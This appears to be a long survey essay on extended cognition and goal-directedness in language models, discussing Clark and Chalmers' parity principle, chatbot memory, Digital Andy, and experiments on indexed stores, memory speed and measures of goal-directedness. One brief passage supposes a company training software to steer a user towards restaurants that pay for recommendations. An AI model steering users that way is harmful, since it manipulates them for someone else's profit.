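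The team's work seems to count as thinking under the parity principle, because we would call it thinking if one person worked out the ship's position in their head. But no single member has the whole ability, and the work doesn't obviously belong to any one member's mind. So it seems we can use the principle to identify a cognitive process without first identifying an agent whose process it is. The argument about prior agents therefore applies more securely to beliefs, which have to be somebody's, than to processes.

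The team still isn't an agent merely because it can find a position, since a satellite navigation device can do that too. The sailors and their superiors supplied the aim of bringing the ship safely into harbour. If the team corrected its members' mistakes and changed its methods to keep the ship safe, it might be an agent in the thin sense, but the evidence would be its pursuit of that goal. Rupert sets such groups aside because it is already hard to say whether groups have mental states at all. He thinks the case for extended minds should first be made for individuals.

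In *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Paul Smart proposes an arrangement in which a machine is at the centre and uses people as resources. This would reverse Otto's situation, but we would still need to show that the machine was the one doing the thinking.

### A chatbot as part of its user

Suppose Nadia has used the same chatbot every day for three years, and it keeps notes of what she tells it in a memory file. She once dictated the museum's address, and she now asks for it as readily as Otto opens his notebook. That note could meet all four conditions. If she asks when the museum opened, which she never knew, the answer fails the fourth condition, as a number from directory enquiries would.

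The chatbot generates a new answer instead of copying the note, so it may change the wording or get a detail wrong. This makes it less like Otto's notebook and more like human memory, which also partly reconstructs what it retrieves.

Easy access to a chatbot depends on the company that runs it. Clark told New Scientist that people who extend their minds with generative AI make themselves vulnerable to losing the service, for instance in a power cut. A short interruption would not disqualify the chatbot as part of the user's mind, just as sleep does not disqualify Inga's memory, but frequent interruptions would.

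Automatic acceptance is harder to satisfy, because chatbots sometimes state falsehoods confidently. Someone who checks every answer is using the chatbot as a source rather than as a memory. Under Clark's conditions, the chatbot becomes part of a trusting user's mind but not a careful user's, so extending one's mind is not always an improvement.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a related worry that notebooks sit in a public space where other people can tamper with them, so we have reason to be on guard in a way we don't with our own memories. Clark replies that Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind as long as he normally has no need to worry about tampering, and would stop counting if he became suspicious. Nadia's chatbot is more exposed than a notebook in a pocket, since the company can change how it behaves for millions of people overnight. If her saved notes are part of her mind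 even so, deleting them could be a serious wrong. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person.

Clark now expects such cases to become common. In an interview that Downes quotes, he says outside information counts as part of a person's mind if it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows, and that people will get used to this through personalised AI. This condition still centres on a living person. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) also ask whether a language model could be extended by a store of text, and conclude that the one they built is not.

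Otto forms his intention first, then opens his notebook. People who work with a chatbot often have a less settled aim. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes students who set a goal, write a prompt, and may then see the problem differently because of the reply. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024), by Xabier Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo, introduces the word "midtended" for cases between intending something and extending one's abilities with a tool. Their examples are drawing and writing with a generative system. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the result as closer to forming an intention than to using any earlier technology.

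Suppose Nadia types "Dear Sam, I'm sorry that", and the software suggests "I missed your exhibition. Can I take you to dinner on Friday?" She had not thought of dinner, but she likes the idea and sends the message. The software has helped to form her intention to take Sam to dinner. Otto's notebook never does this, because it gives him only what he put into it. Nadia already wanted to make peace with Sam, so the argument that a store must join someone who already has aims is still right about her, but she did not have this particular aim until the software suggested it.

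Something can help a person form an intention without having intentions of its own. A poster in a restaurant window has no goals, but it could also have given Nadia the idea of dinner. Unlike the poster, the software responded to her unfinished sentence, much as her own next thought would have. That makes it a better candidate for being part of her thinking, but doesn't yet make it a better candidate for being a second agent.

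*Generative midtended cognition* also considers the risks to authenticity and to people's creative abilities, and the unequal power that generative systems may bring. Nadia could come to accept whatever the software suggests, so that the apologies her friends read would be mostly written by the software. If the company had trained it to steer people towards restaurants that pay to be recommended, her plan for Friday would serve the company's purpose as well as her own.

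## How closely a store and its reader must work together

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. But people often use paper and software for jobs the brain does badly, such as multiplying large numbers or comparing two drafts of a letter. Some philosophers therefore care more about how well inner and outer resources work together on a task than about whether the outer ones resemble something in the head. They call this working together cognitive integration, and it comes in degrees.

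### Resources that differ from the brain

Menary (2007) argues in *Writing as thinking* that making and rearranging written sentences is part of a person's thinking. On this account, people complete complex mental tasks by coordinating brain, body and page. Someone drafting a difficult letter may write a sentence, notice that it contradicts the opening, cross it out and try another. The page helps because the written opening, unlike a memory of it, doesn't change while the writer compares it with the new sentence.

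The philosopher John Sutton's complementarity principle says that outer resources need not copy the format or workings of inner ones, since different parts of a system can contribute different things. The parity principle permits such differences but gives them no role in the argument. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, thinks these differences are often the whole reason for using a tool. For example, people find it hard to see new shapes in a mental image, so artists sketch and discover shapes in the sketch that they couldn't find in their heads.

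*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language agents. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising it, without enlarging anyone's memory. In the same way, an agent with a memory file can pick a customer's address out of the text that the harness retrieves instead of producing it from its weights. Zhou and colleagues treat the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as a design choice, and avoid stronger claims about what belongs to a mind.

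Complementarity can't serve as a test of what belongs to a mind, because too many things complement the brain. Heersmink points out that counting them all would make the mind absurdly large.

### Degrees of integration

Heersmink offers eight measures, rather than a rule, for judging how closely a person and a resource work together. Sutton had earlier proposed similar dimensions in *Distributed cognition* (2008). Heersmink developed the measures for people, but one can try them on a language agent's memory file.

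| Measure | What it concerns | A language agent's memory file |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Whether information goes one way (a timetable), out and back (a shopping list) or to and fro in steps that build on each other (drafting an essay) | To and fro, if the model revises the file as it works |
| Reliability | Whether the resource is there when the person needs it | High while the harness works properly |
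| Durability | How long and how often the person uses it | Anything from one task to several years |
| Trust | Whether the person takes its contents to be true | Often high, but the model may favour what it learned in training |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention it takes to use | Unclear |
| Informational transparency | How easily the person understands the contents | High, if the notes are in ordinary language |
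| Individualisation | How far the person has adapted it to their own needs | High, if the model wrote the notes for its own tasks |
| Transformation | How far use has changed the person and the resource | The file changes but the weights don't |

Procedural transparency is hard to apply to language models because it concerns how much conscious attention someone gives to using a tool. Otto opens his notebook without thinking about how to do it. A model either must write a command to open the file or receives the contents without doing anything, and neither is much like Otto's habit.

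The file does worst on transformation. Someone who uses a map to get around a city for several months learns the streets and can eventually leave the map at home. A model that read the same file every day for a year would need it just as much at the end, unless developers trained the model further.

Heersmink sets no score above which a system counts as an extended mind. A system that scores high on every measure is a clear case of an extended mind, one that scores low on every measure is a clear case of a person using a tool, and there is a large grey area between them. The philosopher Robert Clowes suggested giving transparency and trust priority, at least for memory, but Heersmink declines to rank the measures because ranking them would encourage people to overlook the lower-ranked ones. The scheme therefore describes a system in useful detail, but we can't use it to tell whether a system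 with high trust and low durability is more integrated than one with low trust and high durability.

### Parts that contribute together

Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, proposes a test that does draw a boundary. Rupert starts from the observation that intelligence is flexible. People switch between conversation, cooking and arithmetic, and seem to manage this by using the same mechanisms in many different combinations. His test looks for mechanisms that tend to contribute together across many kinds of intelligent behaviour:

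1. List the mechanisms that have contributed to a subject's intelligent behaviour, and form every possible group of two or more.
2. For each group and each kind of behaviour, work out how likely some members are to contribute, given that all the other members do.
3. Rank these probabilities and find the natural gap between high and low ones.
4. Count how often each mechanism appears in the groups above the gap.
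5. Rank the mechanisms by this count and find the gap again. Those above it make up the cognitive system.

Rupert's example is a person avoiding obstacles using three visual mechanisms and one that controls movement. The visual mechanisms nearly always contribute together. Movement control sometimes works without them, as when someone crosses a familiar room in the dark, but it still appears in many groups with high probabilities. Even four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour produce 50 probabilities, so nobody could complete the procedure for a real person. Rupert intends it as a definition of integration, not as a practical method.

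Suppose a language agent arranges travel, keeps accounts and writes software, and consider four of its parts: the model, the harness, a memory file and a flight-search tool. For each kind of work, each part appears in 38 of the 50 probabilities. If the flight-search tool contributes only to travel, it can appear above the gap at most 38 times, while a memory file that contributes to all three kinds of work could appear up to 114 times. The file might therefore belong to the system while the flight search remained a tool.

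The same reasoning excludes most things people use, such as a corkscrew, which contributes reliably to opening bottles and to nothing else. Rupert allows that a phone might qualify if someone used it for many kinds of task, in varying combinations with their other abilities.

Clark objects that a brain might consist of separate modules that hardly affect one another, in which case the test would break up a single mind. Rupert replies that the test doesn't require mechanisms to interact. Pat and Terry may regularly give to the same charity, for example, without ever having met. This answers Clark's objection, but it means a high score shows only that two parts regularly contribute to the same tasks.

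A language agent's electricity supply contributes to all its tasks too. Rupert counts only mechanisms that contribute "distinctively", which presumably excludes the power supply, but someone then has to judge which contributions are distinctive. Rupert (2021) builds a theory of the self on the test, but the test, like Clark and Chalmers's conditions, presupposes a subject.

### Digital Andy

Smart and colleagues, including Clark himself, built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy by consulting his writings. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique in which software finds relevant passages and puts them into the model's context window.

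The researchers collected 58 of Clark's publications, almost 980,000 words, and divided them into 7,931 paragraphs. A separate program converted each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that paragraphs with similar meanings had similar numbers. When someone asks Digital Andy a question, an app converts the question in the same way and finds the 20 paragraphs with the closest numbers. It then sends these to GPT-3.5, along with the question and an instruction to answer as Clark.

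In December 2023 the researchers put 20 questions to Digital Andy and to the same model without the lookup. When they asked "Who is Otto?", the ordinary model discussed the Germanic origins of the name, while Digital Andy described the man with the notebook. The size of the passages Digital Andy searched also mattered. It answered a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, correctly when it searched paragraphs, because one of them mentioned Lolo. When it searched whole sections, it missed the mention, probably because one mention has little effect on the numbers for a long passage.

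Digital Andy and Otto both answer questions with the help of an outside store, but Smart and colleagues found two problems with comparing them.

Digital Andy's model already knew much of the material. When the researchers turned off the lookup and only told the model to answer as Clark, it explained who Otto was and did nearly as well on some other questions as it had with the lookup on. So unlike Otto's notebook, Digital Andy's store partly duplicated what its user, the model, already had in memory in its weights. Smart and colleagues compare this to Inga using a notebook although she could remember the address. They conclude that duplication does no harm as long as she acts on what she reads, but if she looked at the page and then relied on her memory, the notebook would play no part in her belief.

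It therefore matters whether the model used the passages, and some replies suggest that it did. One question was about the "Dark Room Problem", a puzzle for Clark's theory that brains constantly predict what they will sense. The model's reply linked the problem to Clark's theory only when it had the passages. But the researchers judged the replies informally and collected only one reply to each question, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

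The other problem was that the app, rather than the model, looked up the passages. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but GPT-3.5 did nothing to bring the passages into its context window. The app received the question, searched the store, called the model and displayed the reply. Smart and colleagues ask why we should regard the app as part of an extended model when we could just as well regard the model as part of an extended app. They conclude, mainly for this reason, that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they say in a footnote that they disagreed about how much the problem matters.

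There is some reason to side with the doubters. Memories often come to people unbidden, as when a smell reminds someone of a school corridor, and they are still part of the person's mind. But in those cases we already know that the person has a mind, which we don't know about Digital Andy.

Many newer systems avoid the problem as Smart and colleagues state it. Language agents write their own search commands, and some models search only when they are unlikely to answer well from their weights alone. That makes the store more like Otto's notebook, but even a simple machine can start a lookup, as a supermarket till does whenever it scans a barcode.

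### Finding a page with and without an index

In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) measured how much the organisation of a store matters to a model that has to search it. If an item is equally likely to be on any of N pages, and nothing shows which, a reader will look at (N + 1)/2 pages on average. An index can direct the reader to one of b smaller indexes, each of which divides the remaining pages again, until only one page is left. The reader then needs at most log_b N steps, rounded up, plus one to read the page. With a million pages and b = 100, that means 4 steps instead of about 500,000.

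In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to find the four-letter code paired with a four-digit number. Each page held ten randomly generated pairs, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. It could read a page only by requesting it.

| Items in the store | Pages read without an index (median) | Pages read with an index (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 6 | 1 |
| 200 | 9 | 1 |
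| 500 | 21 | 1 |

Reading the index itself doesn't count as a page here, but the index still cut a typical search of 2,000 items from about 914,000 tokens to 6,000.

To check that the index was responsible, Mainen shuffled its entries so that they pointed to the wrong pages. With 500 items, the model found the right code in 58 percent of trials, compared with 94 percent when the index was correct and 94 percent when there was no index. So the model was following the index, even when it was wrong.

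How well a store works also depends partly on its reader's ability. Mainen put the pages in numerical order but provided no index, so a reader could find a number by opening the middle page, ruling out the half that couldn't contain it, and repeating. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, did this well and needed 5 pages to search 500 items. GPT-4o-mini lost its place and needed 21, as many as when the pages were in random order.

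Mainen then replaced the codes with facts from an encyclopedia, filed under words such as "abattoir" and "acetylene". The model had to consult a main index, then an index to one section, and then the page. It succeeded in 90 percent of trials with 100 entries, but in only 27 percent with 200. In most of the trials with 200 entries it never opened a page of facts, and in 22 out of 30 it used up its allowance of 100,000 tokens. Mainen attributes this to the model recognising the topics and answering from its training instead of looking up the facts.

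But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. When the same facts had a one-level index, the model succeeded in every trial with 200 entries and in 90 percent with 500. It also had no trouble with a store in which item 247 had the value 247, though it could easily have guessed those answers. The failure seems to require both a familiar topic and a longer search. Mainen tried GPT-5.4 only on the random codes, so that model may not share the weakness.

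Still, the experiment turns the worry about Inga ignoring her notebook into something measurable. Smart and colleagues had to infer from the wording of replies whether Digital Andy had used its passages, whereas Mainen could count the pages the model opened. Mainen suggests that a model which consults an indexed store forms an extended cognitive system with it, while one that ignores the store is a "closed" system. If so, the same model with the same kind of index could be part of an extended system when the topic is obscure but not when it is familiar.

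### How often an agent can afford to look

A store can also be too slow to consult. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) argue that speed determines whether an agent can use a store as working memory, which is memory it can check at every step of a task. Khan develops the fast store they used in their tests.

Their first experiment measured how much having a store helped. A user planning a trip mentioned five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, and asked for the full list at the end of a six-turn conversation. The model had access to only the last four messages, which no longer included the requirements. Without a store, four models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family recalled none of the five in any run, even when they were told that earlier messages would disappear. When they could save and retrieve notes, they recalled averages of 3.6 to 4.8 requirements.

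The store had kept every note that the models saved. But the models saved some requirements several times in different words and then read only eight notes, so duplicates crowded out the rest. When Khan and Lipizzi added a check that silently rejected near-duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5. In a later repeat, the smallest model sometimes saved the facts and never looked them up.

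A simpler method worked just as well. Models with no store scored five out of five every time when told to restate all the requirements at the end of each reply, in effect using the conversation as the notebook. This method became more expensive than the store in conversations of 25 turns, because the models had to keep rewriting the list.

The second experiment tested speed. A model received 24 computer-security alerts, half of which repeated earlier ones in different words, and had to decide which to investigate. It could see only the last four exchanges. Before each investigation, ordinary code checked a store for a record of the same investigation. Each turn contained six alerts, and Khan and Lipizzi allowed a total of 100 milliseconds per turn for these checks. They also added an artificial delay to every lookup. When the time ran out, investigations went ahead without a check.

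| Added delay per lookup (milliseconds) | Lookups the agent could afford | Repeated investigations, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 5 | 19 | 0 |
| 15 | 17 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 | 8–9 | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 110 | 0 | 7.2 |

The figures are averages over five sets of alerts for each of two models. The delay never changed what the store returned, so the extra repetitions came entirely from checks the agent had no time to make. With no checks, the models still recognised about five of the twelve duplicates.

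Khan and Lipizzi also give a formula for how many lookups an agent can afford at each step. Suppose a step of reasoning takes r seconds, a lookup takes c seconds, and the agent makes f lookups per step. The step then takes r + fc seconds in all. If lookups may take up at most a share β of that time, then fc can be no more than β(r + fc), and rearranging gives the largest affordable number:

f = β/(1 − β) × r/c

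With β at one tenth and steps of one second, the first part of the formula is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. A fast store on the same computer takes about 0.0001166 seconds per lookup, including the time to convert the query into numbers, so the agent can make about 0.111 × 1/0.0001166, or 953, lookups per step. A remote store takes about 0.312 seconds per lookup when the conversion also runs over the network, so the agent can make only 0.36 lookups per step, or roughly one every three steps.

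The result depends as much on the reader as on the store. If the model took ten seconds over each step, it would have time for 3.6 lookups from the same remote store, so a store that was too slow to be working memory would become fast enough because the model had slowed down. Khan and Lipizzi accept this consequence and think working memory should be relative to the speed of the thinker. They count Otto's notebook as long-term memory because it is too slow to be working memory.

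A store's speed matters less if an agent doesn't have to check it before every action. In another version of the alert test, the harness retrieved the store's contents once at the start of each turn and put them into the context window. The models then repeated only 0.4 to 0.6 investigations on average, nearly as few as with the fast store. This method could miss a duplicate of something the agent had done earlier in the same turn.

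These experiments are in tension with the verdict on Digital Andy. Khan and Lipizzi think the alert-checking agent comes closest to meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions, because the code consults the store before every action and the agent always acts on the answer. But the code makes those lookups, not the model, and that counted against Digital Andy. Both judgements can be right if they concern different things, since the store may be well integrated with the whole agent, including its harness, even though the model never consults it on its own.

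### What the measurements can settle

These experiments are good evidence that some systems depend on their stores. Accuracy fell when Mainen corrupted the index, and repetitions rose when Khan and Lipizzi slowed the store. This is stronger evidence than finding that agents with stores do well, since developers might give stores to agents that were already better.

But Khan and Lipizzi concede Adams and Aizawa's point that such a connection doesn't make the store part of a mind. They claim only that a fast store can fill the role that engineers already call working memory. More precise timings won't settle whether the store is part of the agent or merely something it uses, because people on both sides would expect the same 7.2 repetitions at the longest delay.

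Mainen studied one task, and Khan and Lipizzi studied two. Rupert's test might help more, because it identifies which parts contribute together across many kinds of task. A harness can record what an agent reads and which tools it uses, so researchers could apply a simplified version of the test to several months of varied work and find out whether the memory file groups with the model or with the flight search. Anyone who accepts Rupert's account of integration would then have a reason to draw the boundary in one place rather than another.

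Even a clear boundary would leave open whether the system inside it has goals. A payroll program consults its database before every payment, gets an answer almost at once and always acts on it, but few people would say that it wants anyone to be paid. In the alert experiment, Khan and Lipizzi wrote a rule against repeating work into the code. The agent with the fast store repeated none, but this does not show that avoiding repetition was the agent's goal. The same store would have worked equally well with a rule to investigate every alert twice.

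## What a system needs in order to have goals

A payroll program and a clerk can make the same payments. Philosophers who agree that only the clerk has goals give different reasons. Some say that goals belong to things that have to keep themselves going, such as the clerk but not the program. Others say the clerk has goals because we can't make good sense of what clerks do without mentioning goals. On a third view, goals are states inside the clerk that guide many different actions. These accounts have different implications for language models, and researchers have begun to test parts of the dispute experimentally.

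### Goals as part of staying alive

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde compared definitions of agency from philosophy, psychology, robotics and software engineering. The common core, they found, was a system that does something by itself, in line with some goal or standard. From this they drew three conditions, which Barandiaran and Almendros later applied to language models:

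- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: sustaining itself sets standards by which things go well or badly for the system.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system adjusts its dealings with its surroundings to meet those standards, so it is the source of what it does.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its chemistry makes its parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. If that chemistry stops, the bacterium falls apart, so sugar is good for it and poisons are bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. The bacterium also swims to the sugar itself. If a current carried it there, it would get the same food but wouldn't have acted. Barandiaran and Almendros make the same point about a hospital patient, whose needs a nurse can meet without the patient doing anything.

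People also have goals that do nothing for their survival. The theory explains these goals through habits, which support one another much as chemical reactions do in a cell. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a paragraph right, and doing so helps keep her a philosopher. Her standard for the paragraph comes from the life she has built up, not directly from her need for food.

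By these conditions, a language model has no goals of its own. People build it, power it and repair its computers, so it doesn't sustain itself. Nothing goes badly for the model when it gives a wrong answer, and engineers chose the measure of error used to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model doesn't notice its mistakes until prompted to look for them. Its text resembles purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the training text. A prompt starts the calculation, which then runs its course without the model controlling it.

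Barandiaran and Almendros therefore class language models as automata, machines that carry out long sequences of operations without help but don't set their own standards. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" because it lets people converse with a vast body of writing. They don't mean this dismissively, since unlike an ordinary library, it follows commands in everyday language and can partly check whether a result matches what someone asked for. They also think people can have a genuine experience of conversation with it by filling in the missing partner, much as people do when they imagine talking to an absent friend.

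The conditions may be too strict. A paralysed woman might rely on machines to feed her and keep her breathing, and play chess online by typing with her eyes. Her survival no longer depends on anything she does, yet she is plainly trying to win. A defender of the conditions could reply that her games help sustain habits built over decades and her idea of herself as a chess player. This seems right, but it means that an agent's standards needn't come from keeping a body alive. A machine could then qualify if something in it sustained itself as habits do.

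A model on its own has no such feedback loop, because using it doesn't change its weights. A language agent comes slightly closer. Suppose its memory file contains the note "Always check opening hours twice", and the agent rewrites the file after each task to record how it did the task. Reading the note leads the agent to check twice, and checking twice leads it to keep the note. A defender of the conditions can answer that the agent has nothing at stake, since losing the note would not harm it.

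That answer suggests that the account best explains how things can go well or badly for someone, and so what might make a goal someone's own. It is less convincing about what every goal requires, since a chess program pursues checkmate in the thin sense whether or not it can die.

Language agents also weaken the claim that models only react. When a coding agent runs a test, reads the error message and rewrites its program, it finds its own mistake and responds to a situation it helped to create. People's actions often start with a prompt too, such as a ringing telephone. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make a model more of a source of what happens, and say it can partly rewrite the landscape it rolls through. They still deny that it is an agent, because they think it fails the other two conditions.

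### Explaining behaviour by goals

Dennett approached goals by asking how we explain and predict behavior. We could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the electricity in its circuits, or by studying its program and assuming that it works as designed. Its opponents usually assume instead that it wants to win and knows the rules, and work out what move it ought to make. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. According to interpretationists, any system whose behavior can be successfully predicted this way has beliefs and desires.

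Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. An observer can't work out one without the other. For example, someone who carries an umbrella on a bright morning may expect rain and want to keep dry, or may expect sunshine and want shade.

A good explanation of this kind is accurate, powerful and tractable. It is accurate if its predictions come true, powerful if it tells us a lot that we wouldn't otherwise have expected across many situations, and tractable if people can work out its predictions in a reasonable time. If we suppose that the clerk wants to get home by six, we can predict that the clerk will look for a bus when there are no trains. Calculating what every particle in the clerk's body will do might be more accurate, but nobody could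 do it.

Dennett's example of a failed explanation is that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to. This explanation is simple and never wrong, but it has no predictive power, because we already expected the lectern to stay put.

A language agent that tries one ticket seller after another is much less like the lectern. If we suppose that it wants tickets for Saturday and believes the first seller's page is broken, we can predict its next few steps without knowing anything about its weights. Of the three accounts, interpretationism is therefore the most favourable to language agents.

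Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that a chatbot only produces text, which is too little for its behaviour to reveal any goals. They reply that a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. They also mention PaLM-E, a Google system that joins a language model to a robot arm and can pick out a bag of crisps on request. Other evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers after it had played the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it demanded a smaller share as responder after it had played the proposer.

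Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have goals. A small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to attribute a single goal to the model. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess in one conversation doesn't share the goal of an agent writing a poem in another. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the differences in behaviour.

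Both replies weaken the explanation. If every conversation has its own agent, what we learn about the agent's goals in one conversation doesn't help us predict the next. "It wants to please the user" applies to every conversation, but almost any output might please somebody, so the explanation is weak unless we can say which outputs the goal rules out.

Some sceptics accept that talk of a model's beliefs is useful but regard it as pretence, a stance Millière and Buckner call fictionalist. An interpretationist can ask what more real belief would require, if attributing beliefs to the model explains its behaviour as well as attributing beliefs to a person explains theirs.

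### Representations that guide action

One possible answer is that the pretence leaves out what happens inside the system. Representationalists, including Fodor and Dretske, think that a belief or desire requires an internal state that represents something and has the right kind of effect on the rest of the system. They can therefore deny that Block's lookup robot has beliefs or desires, however sensibly it behaves.

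Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations together with stable dispositions to act. A disposition is a readiness to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises, like the clerk's readiness to look for a bus. A record that never affected what a system did would be neither a belief nor a desire.

Researchers can check this far more easily in a language model than in a brain, by altering the model's internal states, as they did with Othello-GPT's record of the board. But later research suggests that this record comes from many separate and sometimes conflicting rules, and Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves to find a way to win.

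Beliefs have been harder to identify. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Levinstein and the philosopher Daniel Herrmann on probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had learned from. They had probably learned to recognise something that often accompanies truth, such as the style of a simple Wikipedia sentence.

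Goldstein and Levinstein see long programming tasks as striking new evidence of dispositions to act. An agent may break a large job into parts, write code in several files, run tests and revise its plan when they fail. But Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open for three reasons. First, the user sets the goal. Second, an agent without lasting memory starts each session afresh, so it builds up no settled beliefs. Third, Millière has argued that training, standing instructions and users' requests all influence a model without any clear order of priority, which may leave it with a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

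These reasons are weaker than they look. Someone with severe amnesia still wants lunch, and many agents now keep memory files. People also have conflicting desires, such as wanting both to lose weight and to eat dessert. Whether a system has goals depends on how consistent its tendencies stay when its circumstances change, and researchers can test that.

### Changing what an action does

Suppose a mouse always turns left in a maze and finds cheese there. It may want the cheese, or it may turn left wherever the cheese is. An experimenter could swap the passages so that a left turn leads away from the cheese. A mouse that wants cheese will start turning right, perhaps after a few failures, but a clockwork mouse that can only turn left will keep turning left.

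In *Discovering Agents* (2023), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This definition separates having a goal from merely having useful effects. If an engineer wired a thermostat to a cooler by mistake, the thermostat would keep sending the "on" signal as the room got colder. The engineer would notice and change the wiring, so the goal of a warm room seems to belong to the engineer.

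An experimenter could run the same test on a language agent by swapping two of its commands, so that "save" deleted a file and "delete" saved it. The agent would pass if it checked its files and began using the opposite command, which a recording of its earlier commands could not do.

The result depends partly on how long the experimenter waits and what may change in the meantime. A model that kept using the wrong command might learn the right one if developers trained it further. It would then be unclear whether the goal belonged to the model or to a larger system that included its training. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out two other limits of the definition: it gives only a yes or no answer, and researchers must decide beforehand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them.

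### How much a goal helps to predict

MacDermott and colleagues measure the degree to which a system has goals. They start from Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour, and calculate how much it helps.

To do this they need to know what a system with a given goal would do. They assume that it favours better options but may make mistakes, and that its choices are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice among n options, the predicted probability of an option is:

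p(option) = e^(β × value of that option) / sum of e^(β × value) over all n options

Here "value" means how well the option is expected to serve the goal, and β says how reliably the system pursues it. If β is zero, every option is equally likely. If β is very large, the system nearly always takes the best one. The measure compares this prediction with a random guess:

goal-directedness = average of [log p(option chosen) − log (1/n)], using the β that makes the result largest

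The gains add up over a series of choices. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits, and one bit is the most anyone can gain on a choice between two options.

Suppose cheese is on the left or right equally often, and a mouse goes to the correct side in 9 trials out of 10. If finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best β is about 1.1, which gives the correct side a probability of 0.9. In each of the nine successful trials, the prediction gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. In the one failure, it loses about 2.32 bits. The average gain is (9 × 0.85 − 2.32)/10, or about 0.53 bits per choice.

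| System | Gain if the cheese is always on the left (bits) | Gain if the cheese is on each side equally often (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse that finds the cheese 9 times out of 10 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| A recording that always says "left" | 1 | 0 |
| A coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| A mouse that always avoids the cheese | 1 | 1 |

The recording looks perfectly goal-directed until someone moves the cheese, so evidence of a goal has to come from varied situations. The mouse that avoids cheese also gets the highest score, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

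They also tried the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a target square without falling off a cliff. The more randomly the agent moved, the lower it scored. An agent that always made the best moves also scored lower when the target grew from one square to four, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of trying.

On this measure, a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. This excludes the lectern's supposed interest in the weather, but it also excludes a football fan who wears a lucky scarf to help the team win, even though the fan does have that goal. Researchers also need more than a record of past behaviour to apply the measure, because they must be able to test other ways of acting in the same surroundings.

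The choice of goal is a particular problem for language models. If any goal is allowed, a system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly predictable from the goal of doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. Researchers should look for effects beyond the text, such as a ticket booked in someone's name.

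Kenton's test and this one concern goals in the thin sense and look only at behaviour, so Block's lookup robot would pass both.

### Do models use what they can do?

A system that misses a target may lack a goal, or may only lack skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses on a task:

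goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give 15 centimetres, and the model's skills would allow 19. If it reaches 18, its score is 3/4. A less skilled model could still score 1 by building the tallest tower its own skills allow.

Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but readings had a typical error of 10 percent, so a careful estimate required several measurements. The researchers tested each model's measuring ability separately by asking it for the height of a single block. They then ran 10,000 simulations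 to estimate what towers it would build if it measured equally well in the full task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, and building them despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

Each model attempted each task 30 times with each number of blocks. No model used its abilities fully in the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one trial, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but started building without doing so. In another trial, with four blocks, it measured the two most promising ones four times each and built the best possible tower.

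To check whether long tasks simply confuse models, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task, so length was not the full explanation. They also ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

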